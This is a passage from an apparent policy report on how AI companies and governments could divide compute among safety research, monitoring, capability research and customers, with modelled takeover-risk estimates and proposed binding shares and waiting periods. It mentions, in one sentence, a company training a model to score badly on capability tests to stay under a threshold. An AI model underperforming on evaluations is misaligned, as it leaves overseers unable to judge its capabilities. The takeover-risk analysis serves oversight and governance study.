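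Another is how much compute already goes to capability research. Taking one percentage point of a company's compute from research slows it less when research has 65 percent than when it has 50. Gan finds that when capability research takes more than 64 percent, it is a better source of compute for safety than serving customers, even if customers could use all the compute it frees up. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, so by Gan's reasoning the company should get compute for more safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and employees' everyday use, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

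Anthropic keeps these chips in research even though customers want more compute, so it must value them there more than the revenue they would otherwise earn. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which benefits the company much more than it benefits the public. This strengthens the case for taking compute from research, although the argument relies on one company's finances during very fast growth.

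A larger sacrifice also strengthens the case for taking compute from capability research, because once customers have only a fifth of the compute left, they lose a great deal with each further unit taken from them. The next table shows the lowest risk Gan found at each level of sacrifice, starting from 75 percent.

| Services given up during the period | Only customers give up compute | Research may too, and customers can use the released compute | Research may too, and they can't |
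|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

The choice of source changes the risk by less than one percentage point at the smallest sacrifice, where spending early matters far more. It becomes important when a regulator wants to bring the risk well below half.

### How large a sacrifice is worth making

Gan does not say which row of that table to choose, because he never converts risk and lost services into a common unit. Jones does something close to that for the whole economy. He points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its GDP, through reduced activity, to deal with a roughly 0.3 percent risk of death. He also uses estimates, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, that value a life at around $10 million in the United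 States. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than the country's annual GDP per person.

Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified under most of the inputs he considers, even if people put no value on future generations. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year. Anthropic may have spent about $350 million on safety compute in half a year. The national figure is several hundred times that annual rate, although Anthropic is only part of the national effort.

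Gan's main sacrifice looks small by the same standard. An 11.5 percent loss of services during the 18 months is about 0.4 percent of the services customers would receive over five years. If the risk at full speed were only 5 percent, spending the compute early would lower it to about 2.6 percent. By Jones's method, that reduction of 2.4 percentage points is worth more than two years of GDP per person. If losing control of AI killed only one person in ten, the reduction would still be worth roughly a quarter of a year's GDP per person.

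The size of the sacrifice therefore depends much more on whether safety spending works than on how people value their lives. The spending Jones considers has years to build capacity, while a laboratory in the middle of an 18-month period can only divide the chips it already has or has ordered. The laboratory's customers would also bear the burden of work that protects everyone. Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used for AI, should fund safety research.

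A regulator willing to interrupt service could go much further. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a plan in which the laboratory first puts all its compute into safety, then follows its original capability path on a later schedule. It can do this because, after a year of growth, research that once took 50 percent of its compute takes only 12.5 percent. In the cheapest version that keeps monthly risk under a fixed ceiling, the laboratory spends 7.5 months on safety alone, then gives 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers until the end.

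This plan leaves a risk of about 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose about 4 percent of their services over five years, but about half over the first two years, including all of them during the first 7.5 months. A company serving hospitals and banks could hardly switch off its models for that long, so the services index probably understates the loss.

### What the results rest on

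The AI Futures Project supplied the main risk figures as an illustration. In addition to the 18-month and 75 percent figures, it judged that a system in which outside assessors cap each company's risk could reduce the chance of takeover to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan represented this system as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety work continuing at its usual share, and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

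The 0.086 in the formula for safety knowledge therefore comes from a judgment about risk. Nobody has measured how much an experiment reduces the chance of losing control. The best early plan leaves the risk at 58 percent instead of 51 if the pause would lower it only to 50 percent, and at 43 percent if the pause would lower it to 30 percent.

The results get much worse if safety research is less productive than assumed and the dangers stay the same. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, going at full speed leads to catastrophe 98 percent of the time, and raising the safety share to 14.5 percent throughout lowers that only to 97 percent. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down by holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would raise the risk by about five percentage points in Gan's scenario, because the laboratory would spend more months with dangerous models and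 learn nothing from the extra time.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the laboratory reaches top-expert-dominating AI, perhaps because such an AI, if still under control, can help align its successors. If state risk instead continued at a quarter of its final rate, fading as safety knowledge grew, the risk would be 96 percent at full speed and 85 percent with the constant 14.5 percent safety share. If it continued at the full final rate, the risk with that share would be 99 percent. The comparison between customers and capability research barely changes, with the break-even share rising from 63.5 to about 66 percent. The model is therefore more reliable on who should give up compute than on how much safer the world would be.

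The regulator in the model can see every use of compute and enforce every share, and the laboratory has no aims of its own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) replaces this laboratory with three that race for a commercial prize. Each gains from arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. If a rule makes all three give 25 percent of their compute to safety but leaves them free to choose how much goes to capability research, the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. The risk is 4 percent when the three agree on one research share that serves their joint interest. But with safety at its usual 5 percent, such an agreement stretches the period from 18 to 69 months.

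The difference suggests that a safety share does much less when laboratories can still race with the rest of their compute. The size of the difference depends on how strongly Gan assumes laboratories want to win, which he set so that racing laboratories would put half their compute into research. A 69-month period is also far longer than the one-year lead over China, so an agreement among American companies alone probably could not last that long.

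### Spending early or waiting for better AI

Gan gives three reasons to devote more compute to safety early. Knowledge gained in month 1 protects the laboratory in every later month, compared with only one month for knowledge gained in month 17. Customers also lose less early on, because the models are weaker and a given share of compute serves fewer customers. Under his assumptions, the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls by at least 10 percent a month as long as the regulator is free to adjust both.

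Part of this depends on the model's odd assumption that safety knowledge grows with the share of compute used for safety, so 5 percent in month 18 adds no more knowledge than 5 percent in month 0, even though it is eight times as many chips. If knowledge instead grew with the square root of the number of chips, the growth of compute would no longer be a reason to use it on safety early, but the other two reasons would remain.

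Older growth models suggest the opposite. In Jones's 2016 model, a society values extra consumption less as it gets richer, so it moves resources toward saving lives. Gan's model leaves out this effect because its regulator values a unit of services the same at every date. The effect may be small over 18 months, unless AI makes people far richer in that time.

The AI Futures Project argues that time late in the period is worth more because the AIs are smarter by then and can help with alignment and governance. It objects to holding capability research to a constant share partly because most of the extra time comes while the AIs are less capable. This is the strongest reason for waiting, and Gan tests it with a 12-month pause in which all capability-research compute goes to safety, after which the laboratory resumes its original pace. The table shows the best month to start, depending on whether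 stronger models make safety research more productive and whether early discoveries still apply to later models.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
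| The same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last row, and even there it lowers the risk by just three percentage points. When its results last, the pause at the start already removes about 90 percent of later danger, so a more productive pause later can remove little more. Waiting too long is much worse. A pause that starts after about month 17 raises the total danger, because the laboratory's model is already dangerous during the pause.

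The test may favor early spending too much, however. Gan assumes that stronger models make capability research ten times as productive but safety research at most three times as productive. That gap is plausible if capability research has clearer measures of success, as alignment researchers often argue. But a planner who expects AI labor to help both equally would have to rerun the comparison with a tenfold rise for safety research too.

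How long early knowledge stays useful is just as uncertain. Some of the alignment methods that Anthropic's agents found on small models also worked on larger ones, but another brought no significant improvement on a production model. By testing the same methods on each new generation of models, a laboratory could learn how quickly they lose effectiveness and which row of the table applies to it.

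The philosopher Toby Ord asked a similar question about human work in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014). He saw one main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. People working long before a danger arrives can't see clearly what will help. He also gave four reasons to start early. Choosing a direction is easier before a field has committed itself, people who improve their skills early use them for longer, early recruits can bring in others, and some problems have to be solved in steps that extra workers can't do at the same time. Ord concluded that the following decade should go mainly to choosing directions, building skills and growing the field, and that most research on specific dangers should come later.

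Nearsightedness corresponds roughly to the half of early knowledge that is lost in Gan's table. But Ord was writing about decades, while Gan's analysis starts only when AI can already automate software engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project give median estimates for that milestone between 2027 and 2030. By then much of the nearsightedness should be gone, because researchers can experiment on models close to the dangerous ones. A planner can therefore follow both Ord and Gan by preparing tests and tools before Automated Coder and raising the safety share sharply once it arrives, since each month of delay leaves less time for the results to be useful.

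Gan's timing rule fits research better than monitoring. He treats safety knowledge as protecting the laboratory even after the work stops, as a good training method might, but a monitor protects only while it runs. In his best plan, the safety share has fallen to 5 percent by the last three months, when three quarters of the full-speed danger occurs and the laboratory is probably running the most agents. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute for the work it covers, as OpenAI estimated, a laboratory that monitored everything would need about 17 percent of its compute for monitoring alone. A safety budget for this period should therefore start high to support research, then shift to monitoring as the agents multiply instead of shrinking to 5 percent.

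## What can governments allocate, and to whom?

The regulator in Gan's model has more power over compute than any real government. Governments own some supercomputers, employ specialists in AI security institutes and have negotiated early access to new models, and they can divide these among safety uses as they like. But companies own or rent nearly all the chips that run the best AI, so a government that wants to use them has to buy access, bargain for it or rely on a law that lets it order companies to provide it.

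### Public chips

Britain's main public resource is the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers, small firms and start-ups free compute. The science ministry said in a January press release (DSIT (2026)) that expanding it at least twentyfold by 2030 would cost over £1 billion. Its largest cluster, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. That is about half a percent of the compute Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had in 2025. Twenty times as many chips would be about a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 total, and OpenAI will have more by 2030.

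Start-ups also want these chips. The UK government's investment fund for AI companies received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much if it ran nonstop and did nothing else. The government has guaranteed dedicated compute to both the unit that invests in start-ups and its AI Security Institute, which tests models and researches their risks. The institute therefore doesn't have to compete with each new applicant. It is unclear how many GPU hours either guarantee covers.

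Researchers can use public chips to repeat Chen and colleagues' alignment experiments, which trained small open models, but not to run Claude or GPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't share the weights. A government that wants the most capable AI labor therefore has to get it from the companies, however many chips it owns.

### The two institutes

The US counterpart of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At $2 per chip-hour, spending the whole budget on compute would keep about 570 chips running for a year. The budget is about 3 percent of what Anthropic may have spent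 on safety compute in six months.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | Roughly $60–80 million, judging by press comparisons with the US center | $10 million |
| Staff | More than three times as many as the US center in July 2026 | Less than a third of the UK number |
| Planned increase | An extra £120 million in the October 2026 budget | $20 million a year in a House bill that hasn't become law |
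| Compute | Guaranteed access to public clusters | Unclear |
| Access to new models | Tested Mythos and Fable before release | Tests models, but companies can limit its access |

The budget range comes from two comparisons. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times the American center's, and in November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put it at about eight times. The later figure may include some of the new money.

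The institutes also differ in what they can do with their access. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the British institute was one of only a few organizations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Transformer notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's published safety documents credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. The center has good technical staff, but the White House removed its new director in April after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. By November it still had no permanent leader, and its officials were reporting informally to the White House.

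Neither institute can compel a company to cooperate. More money would let them test more models, but a company could still limit what they saw.

### How a government would divide its share

A government can pay for safety work that laboratories have little reason to fund, and Britain's October 2026 budget shows how this changes the division of labor and compute among safety uses. The amounts below come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), except the amount for the unit for rogue agents, which comes from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

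| Use | What the money pays for | New money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological defense | An AI biosecurity laboratory, disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £165 million | 36% |
| Cyber defense | AI tools to defend networks and find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure | £130 million | 29% |
| Evaluation and related research | The AI Security Institute | £120 million | 26% |
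| Response to incidents | A unit to investigate and respond to rogue AI agents | £40 million | 9% |

Defense gets almost two-thirds of the new money, and more than half of that goes to biological defense. None of the items is mainly for coordination, although the institute's work on technical standards could help countries check compliance with an agreement. The table covers only new funding, not existing spending or compute.

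Most of the AI labor for the new biosecurity laboratory will come from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered it up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million the government is putting into the laboratory. The credits give the laboratory access to the best models, which public chips can't run, but they leave the government dependent on the donors. The government also can't easily move the credits to cyber defense if that suddenly becomes more urgent.

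Governments have more trouble getting people than credits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts who test models can easily earn more in the private sector. MeriTalk reported in April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American infrastructure, had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, and that the administration wanted to cut its budget by another $707 million. An agency this short of staff could run thousands of copies of a model to look for flaws but have nobody to contact the utilities that need to fix them.

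Governments also reorganize slowly. When Britain merged its science ministry into a larger department, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko said that such a change takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. Cotra's whole crunch time lasts 12 months. A government would do better to hire people and settle who is in charge before crunch time begins, and to keep some money unassigned for whatever turns out to be most urgent.

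### The Institute for Progress plan

The Institute for Progress (IFP) published its plan in August 2026 in response to the July letter from AI company employees. Under the plan, the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If that research passed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move compute and staff out of it. Companies could use these resources to make automation safer, through alignment research or better defenses for society, or to spread the benefits of existing AI by serving more customers and building new applications.

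IFP does not think the current state of AI justifies such a shift. It wants the government to prepare by taking steps that would be cheap or useful even if the risks proved small. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they aren't certain the benefits of slowing the riskiest research outweigh the downsides, especially if the government regulates badly.

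The thresholds are still only examples, such as an AI finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, or a set amount of harm from incidents in which AI acts against its developers' intentions. IFP doesn't propose a percentage for safety either. It would leave the US center to write guidelines on how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment, and how to move staff and compute without ruining the companies.

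Companies that move compute out of capability research could give it all to customers and none to safety. The invented company has 500 units of compute for capability research, 450 for customers and 50 for safety. If it passed a threshold and moved 200 units out of capability research, it would probably prefer to give them all to customers, since customers pay, and leave safety with 50. Slower capability research would still give safety researchers more time, as in Gan's model. But a government that wanted more safety work would have to pay for it or require companies to give safety a minimum share of the compute they moved.

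The choice of two destinations has advantages. A company would lose less money, so it would have less reason to resist, and its customers would get better service instead of worse. Some of those customers are hospitals, banks and software maintainers that need AI labor for defense.

Several of IFP's recommendations would add to what the government itself can use.

| Proposal | Cost or size | What it would add |
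|---|---|---|
| A larger US center | At least $84 million a year and 184 staff | Staff working inside AI companies, and contracts that could subsidize compute for their alignment teams |
| Shared hardware for testing verification tools | Over $3 million for one large system, tens of millions for an ideal cluster | Equipment that engineers can tamper with and try to break |
| A secure government data center | $37–50 million for a pilot, $277–345 million at full scale, by RAND's estimates | A place to test dangerous models and run sensitive ones |
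| "Operation Patchlight" | Three years | AI security tools and free compute for defenders of critical infrastructure |
| A national early-warning system for diseases | $80 million a year | Faster detection of new pathogens |

The US center's present budget would buy three of the large systems in the second row and nothing else. Hardware alone wouldn't achieve much, though. IFP says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical ways to verify AI agreements.

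IFP also proposes tightening export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and a lead of about eight months, which better policy might extend to more than two years in the best case. A longer lead would let American companies put more compute into safety, but they could also use the extra time to build stronger models.

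### Giving orders to chip owners

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the American law that comes closest to a power to allocate compute. Section 101 (50 U.S.C. § 4511) allows the president to make companies fill some orders before others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities, where this promotes the national defense. The act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market.

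A priority order could move a water utility to the front of the queue for chips, at the usual price. An allocation order could require every large data center to reserve, say, 5 percent of its chips for defenders. But a utility could do little with chips without a model, so an order would also have to cover the service of running a model.

The AI Futures Project has claimed that the US government could already require companies to slow frontier development with almost no further preparation. A commenter on its post disagreed, arguing that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or frontier training runs. He also argued that the allocation power exists to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centers produce less would reverse its purpose. He expected a rule to take 12 to 24 months, after which a single judge could block it.

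His objection is much stronger against a cap on capability research than against a transfer of compute to defenders. Under a transfer, the data centers would do as much work as before, but for different people. There is also a peacetime precedent from April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 101 to hold back exports of masks and gloves that American hospitals needed. The rule took effect at once because regulations under the act have their own procedure, which normally requires only 30 days of public comment and lets an agency skip the comment period in an emergency. A temporary order to help utilities during a wave of cyberattacks might therefore survive in court, but an order to reserve chips for research on aligning future models would rest on a looser idea of national defense.

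The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a weaker basis for dividing up compute. It lets the president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes at least largely from abroad. This could cover a foreign company renting American chips, but it fits poorly when an American company trains a model on its own chips in Texas. The same reader pointed to *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the act doesn't authorize tariffs. By his account, the court ruled against the government partly because no earlier president had used the act to impose tariffs, and no president has used it to slow a technology either. The ruling matters less for blocking foreign customers, because the act explicitly mentions blocking transactions.

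So far the US government has used its powers over AI companies mainly to get information and to restrict models. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their frontier AI work, but it never finished a rule that would have made the reporting permanent. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, but neither action directed chips to safety work.

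Congress could pass a clearer law. The reader who doubted the existing powers estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, which could easily be too late. Another reader replied that Congress had passed emergency bills within days of the September 11 attacks. Acting that quickly would help most if someone had already drafted the bill and the government had already decided who should get the compute.

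### A utility, a vaccine laboratory and an inspectorate

Suppose a power utility wants AI to search its control software for flaws, a vaccine laboratory wants designs against a family of viruses, and a treaty inspectorate wants to find weaknesses in its own monitoring equipment before a rival does. The closest thing the United States has to a body for comparing these requests is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its subjects include energy, water and biosecurity, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But it was set up to write a report within 120 days, and nothing suggests that it can allocate compute.

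Under the Defense Production Act, the Department of Commerce would probably make the decision. A 2012 executive order gives allocation power over energy to the Department of Energy, over health resources to the Department of Health and Human Services, and over most other goods and services, presumably including compute, to Commerce. Energy could argue for the utility, and Health and Human Services for the vaccine laboratory. The inspectorate would have the weakest support, since it has no treaty to enforce yet. IFP would also put Commerce in charge of frontier AI, with the US center advising the agencies responsible for disease and cybersecurity.

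Officials could start by asking how much compute each claimant can use. In this invented case, they have 600,000 chip-hours to give out in a month.

| Claimant | Chip-hours requested | Chip-hours it can use this month | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power utility | 50,000 | 50,000 | The size of its software |
| Vaccine laboratory | 600,000 | 100,000 | It can test only 200 designs a month |
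| Treaty inspectorate | 400,000 | 400,000 | Nothing yet, since copies can try many attacks at once |

The claimants have requested 75 percent more chip-hours than are available, but together they can use only 550,000, so there is enough for everyone. If the supply fell to 300,000, officials would have to rank the claimants. They might put the utility first because its request is small and it can install repairs during a maintenance shutdown in five weeks. If the vaccine laboratory already had a two-month backlog of designs to test, it could wait, and the inspectorate would get the remaining 250,000 chip-hours.

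Officials should also ask who would do the work without their help. A large utility could pay for its own compute, so a priority order would help it more than a subsidy, but an inspectorate has no customers to charge and may need the subsidy. An emergency can change any ranking of uses. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on October 22, 2026, after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. For the next few days, compute would have been worth more for repairs than for almost any use in vaccine design.

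In practice, influence may count for more than any of these grounds. Transformer describes the decision to block Mythos and Fable as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, in which the US center's tests seem to have mattered little. That system would favor a utility company with good lobbyists over a treaty inspectorate. Publishing the grounds and the amounts in advance would make favoritism easier to spot, but some of the reasons would have to stay secret, because a utility's request could show attackers where its software is weak.

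## Which binding commitments have been proposed?

A government could require every leading AI company to set aside part of its scarce compute for safety, instead of deciding case by case who gets it. Companies could also bind themselves, as OpenAI seemed to do with its 2023 pledge. Since 2024, researchers and company leaders have proposed rules that would set minimum shares of compute for safety, restrict when a new model may help build the next one, or limit how much risk a company may run.

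### Minimum shares

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their *Science* article, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, did not tie the request to any triggering event, and it set the share in money rather than compute. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in the week it measured. A third would be more than five times that share, although the article included a broader range of work in its third.

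In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed rules that would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. The group would apply these minimums at roughly the Automated Coder stage, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. It drew up the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative.

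The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if a company used all of it for capability research. The government would raise it to 25 percent once the rule was producing safety results without too much capability spillover. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to AI safety nonprofits. This might ease Cotra's worry that outsiders won't be able to buy AI labor when they most need it, but donated compute wouldn't give them access to the company's best model.

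The customer minimum would let companies keep earning money while they slowed down, but it would also create a loophole, because an outside firm could use a company's model to generate training data and sell it back to the company. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a simpler rule that would cap capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027. Companies could use the rest for other work, such as serving customers and safety research. They estimate that the cap would delay the period of very rapid AI progress by a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to put a more durable policy in place. They count any work that makes models stronger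 as capability research, even if it also helps safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's definition, which counted a mixed project as capability work if it advanced both equally.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, calls for at least 25 percent of compute to go to safety by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. The share would keep rising as models improved.

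The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where ptd finds that safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. The 205 seems to come from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the 2026 hack of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, at $3 to 6 billion. At the time of the hack, the strongest public model scored 169. ptd assumes that every five points double the danger, a simplification ptd concedes is inaccurate. An AI disaster would then match Chernobyl after seven or eight doublings, at a score between about 203 and 208.

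The model that scored 169 was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had put it at 167 in September. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi says in *AI #195* that it matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, but he gives no number. The frontier may now be somewhat above 169. If it rose by 15 points a year, it would reach 205 in a little over two years.

That would be late, because top-expert-dominating AI arrives at 210 points in the AI Futures Project's model. Five points would take about four months at the same speed, and less if AI was accelerating its own development. ptd admits that asking for only 25 percent so close to that milestone seems like "a bad joke" next to the stricter plans, but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a useful precedent. In Gan's model, a safety share that rose only in the last few months would miss most of the benefit of spending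 early.

A public score is easier to observe than Automated Coder, which depends on what a company's managers would privately prefer. But a company could keep a stronger model in-house, where Epoch AI couldn't score it, or train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect such training.

| Proposal | Trigger | Requirement | Of what total | Who enforces it |
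|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | None | At least a third for safety and ethical use | AI research budgets | Nobody |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | About Automated Coder | At least 70% for outside customers, and a safety minimum rising from 5% to 25% | All compute | The government, through auditors |
| Larsen and Dean, November 2026 | A date, January 2027 | At most 15% for capability research | All compute | Companies at first, with outside auditors |
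| ptd, November 2026 | A score of 205 on the ECI | 25% for safety, then more | "Compute", with no total named | Companies, perhaps under government pressure |

The invented company uses 500 of its 1,000 units of compute for capability research, 450 for customers and 50 for safety. It would already meet the AI Futures Project's starting minimum. The full version would require 700 units for customers and 250 for safety, leaving 50 for capability research, a tenth of what it has now. If the company's spending matched its use of chips, Bengio's proposal of one third would give safety about 183 of the 550 units used for capability and safety research. ptd's 25 percent would be 250 units if it applied to all compute, or 138 if it applied only to research compute. Larsen and Dean's cap would free 350 units from capability research, but the company could give them all to customers and leave safety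 with 50.

### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The outline does not include a minimum share for safety. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Under the pacing principle, the law could block a company from training or using a model that passed a capability threshold without matching progress on safety.

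Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own, a 14-day ban on using a new frontier model for capability research. The model may still do alignment, safety and security work during that time. Amodei, quoted in Reece (2026), *Today's AI safety posts*, says even a short wait prevents "the tightest version" of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving its successor, and gives researchers more time to study the model first. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

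The rule does not guarantee any compute for safety work. Anthropic could run ten copies of the model on alignment, use the remaining chips for capability research by older models, and still comply.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays are longer than the wait, presumably because each new generation of models has to wait in turn. They are still short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the 60-day wait would gain only about a third of a year.

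*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait before developers use a new model internally, starting at ten days and perhaps working up to 90. During the wait, employees could use the model only for safety testing. The wait might have to grow because some problems appear only when models work in large groups or on long tasks. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example if only the new model could stop a harmful one. The developer could continue training the model during the wait, because annawang expects that a ban would lead developers to submit fewer versions for testing. The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer delay, under which any model a company uses for AI research must have been trained at least nine months earlier.

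Anthropic's rule is not legally binding. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety work. A project to make Claude better at finding errors in its own code, for example, could count as either.

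### What companies have to do now

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, none of which involves a minimum share of compute. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic's Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its commitments.

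California and New York require developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and reports on each model's abilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. California's law, SB 53, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but doesn't set rules for how developers divide their chips.

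The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It must also record how much compute it used for training, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see that record. The Act does not require a company to reserve a share of its compute for safety.

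The main federal bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, wouldn't have changed this. According to Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, it would turn the California and New York approach into national law and permanently override the states. It would also allow emergency shutdown orders, but on his first look it doesn't require companies to keep catastrophic risk below any level. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and permanently ban superintelligent AI.

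A strong law will be hard to pass, even though the Democrats won both houses in November. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks narrower measures that both parties like, such as requiring companies to protect model weights from theft, have a better chance.

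Companies could agree among themselves on a share, but the leading ones might need an exemption from antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's September essay that a few companies with similar commercial interests shouldn't write the rules behind such an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Cohere might have to follow rules written by its larger American rivals.

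No company had promised a specific share of its AI labor when Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours in October 2025. Parekh's list of voluntary steps for Anthropic includes a pause in the general release of new frontier models, but no such promise. It is unclear whether another company has made one since. Until one does, companies could at least publish their current allocation. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the longer version of their proposal, recommend that companies include it in the safety frameworks they already publish under SB 53, and later in financial disclosures, where a false figure could bring penalties.

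### Fixed shares or limits on risk

The AI Futures Project has proposed compute shares, but it would prefer a limit on risk if the government could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover in the coming period, and the law would require the company to keep that chance below a ceiling, perhaps 1 percent a month. The group acknowledges that this ceiling is enormously high compared with aviation, where American regulators allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

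The 1 percent comes from the group's example in which regulation lowers the risk of a takeover from 75 to about 40 percent. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42 percent. Over a longer period, the monthly ceiling would have to be lower to keep the same total. Over 30 months, a 1 percent ceiling would allow a combined risk of about 60 percent, and keeping it at 40 percent would require a ceiling of just under 0.6 percent.

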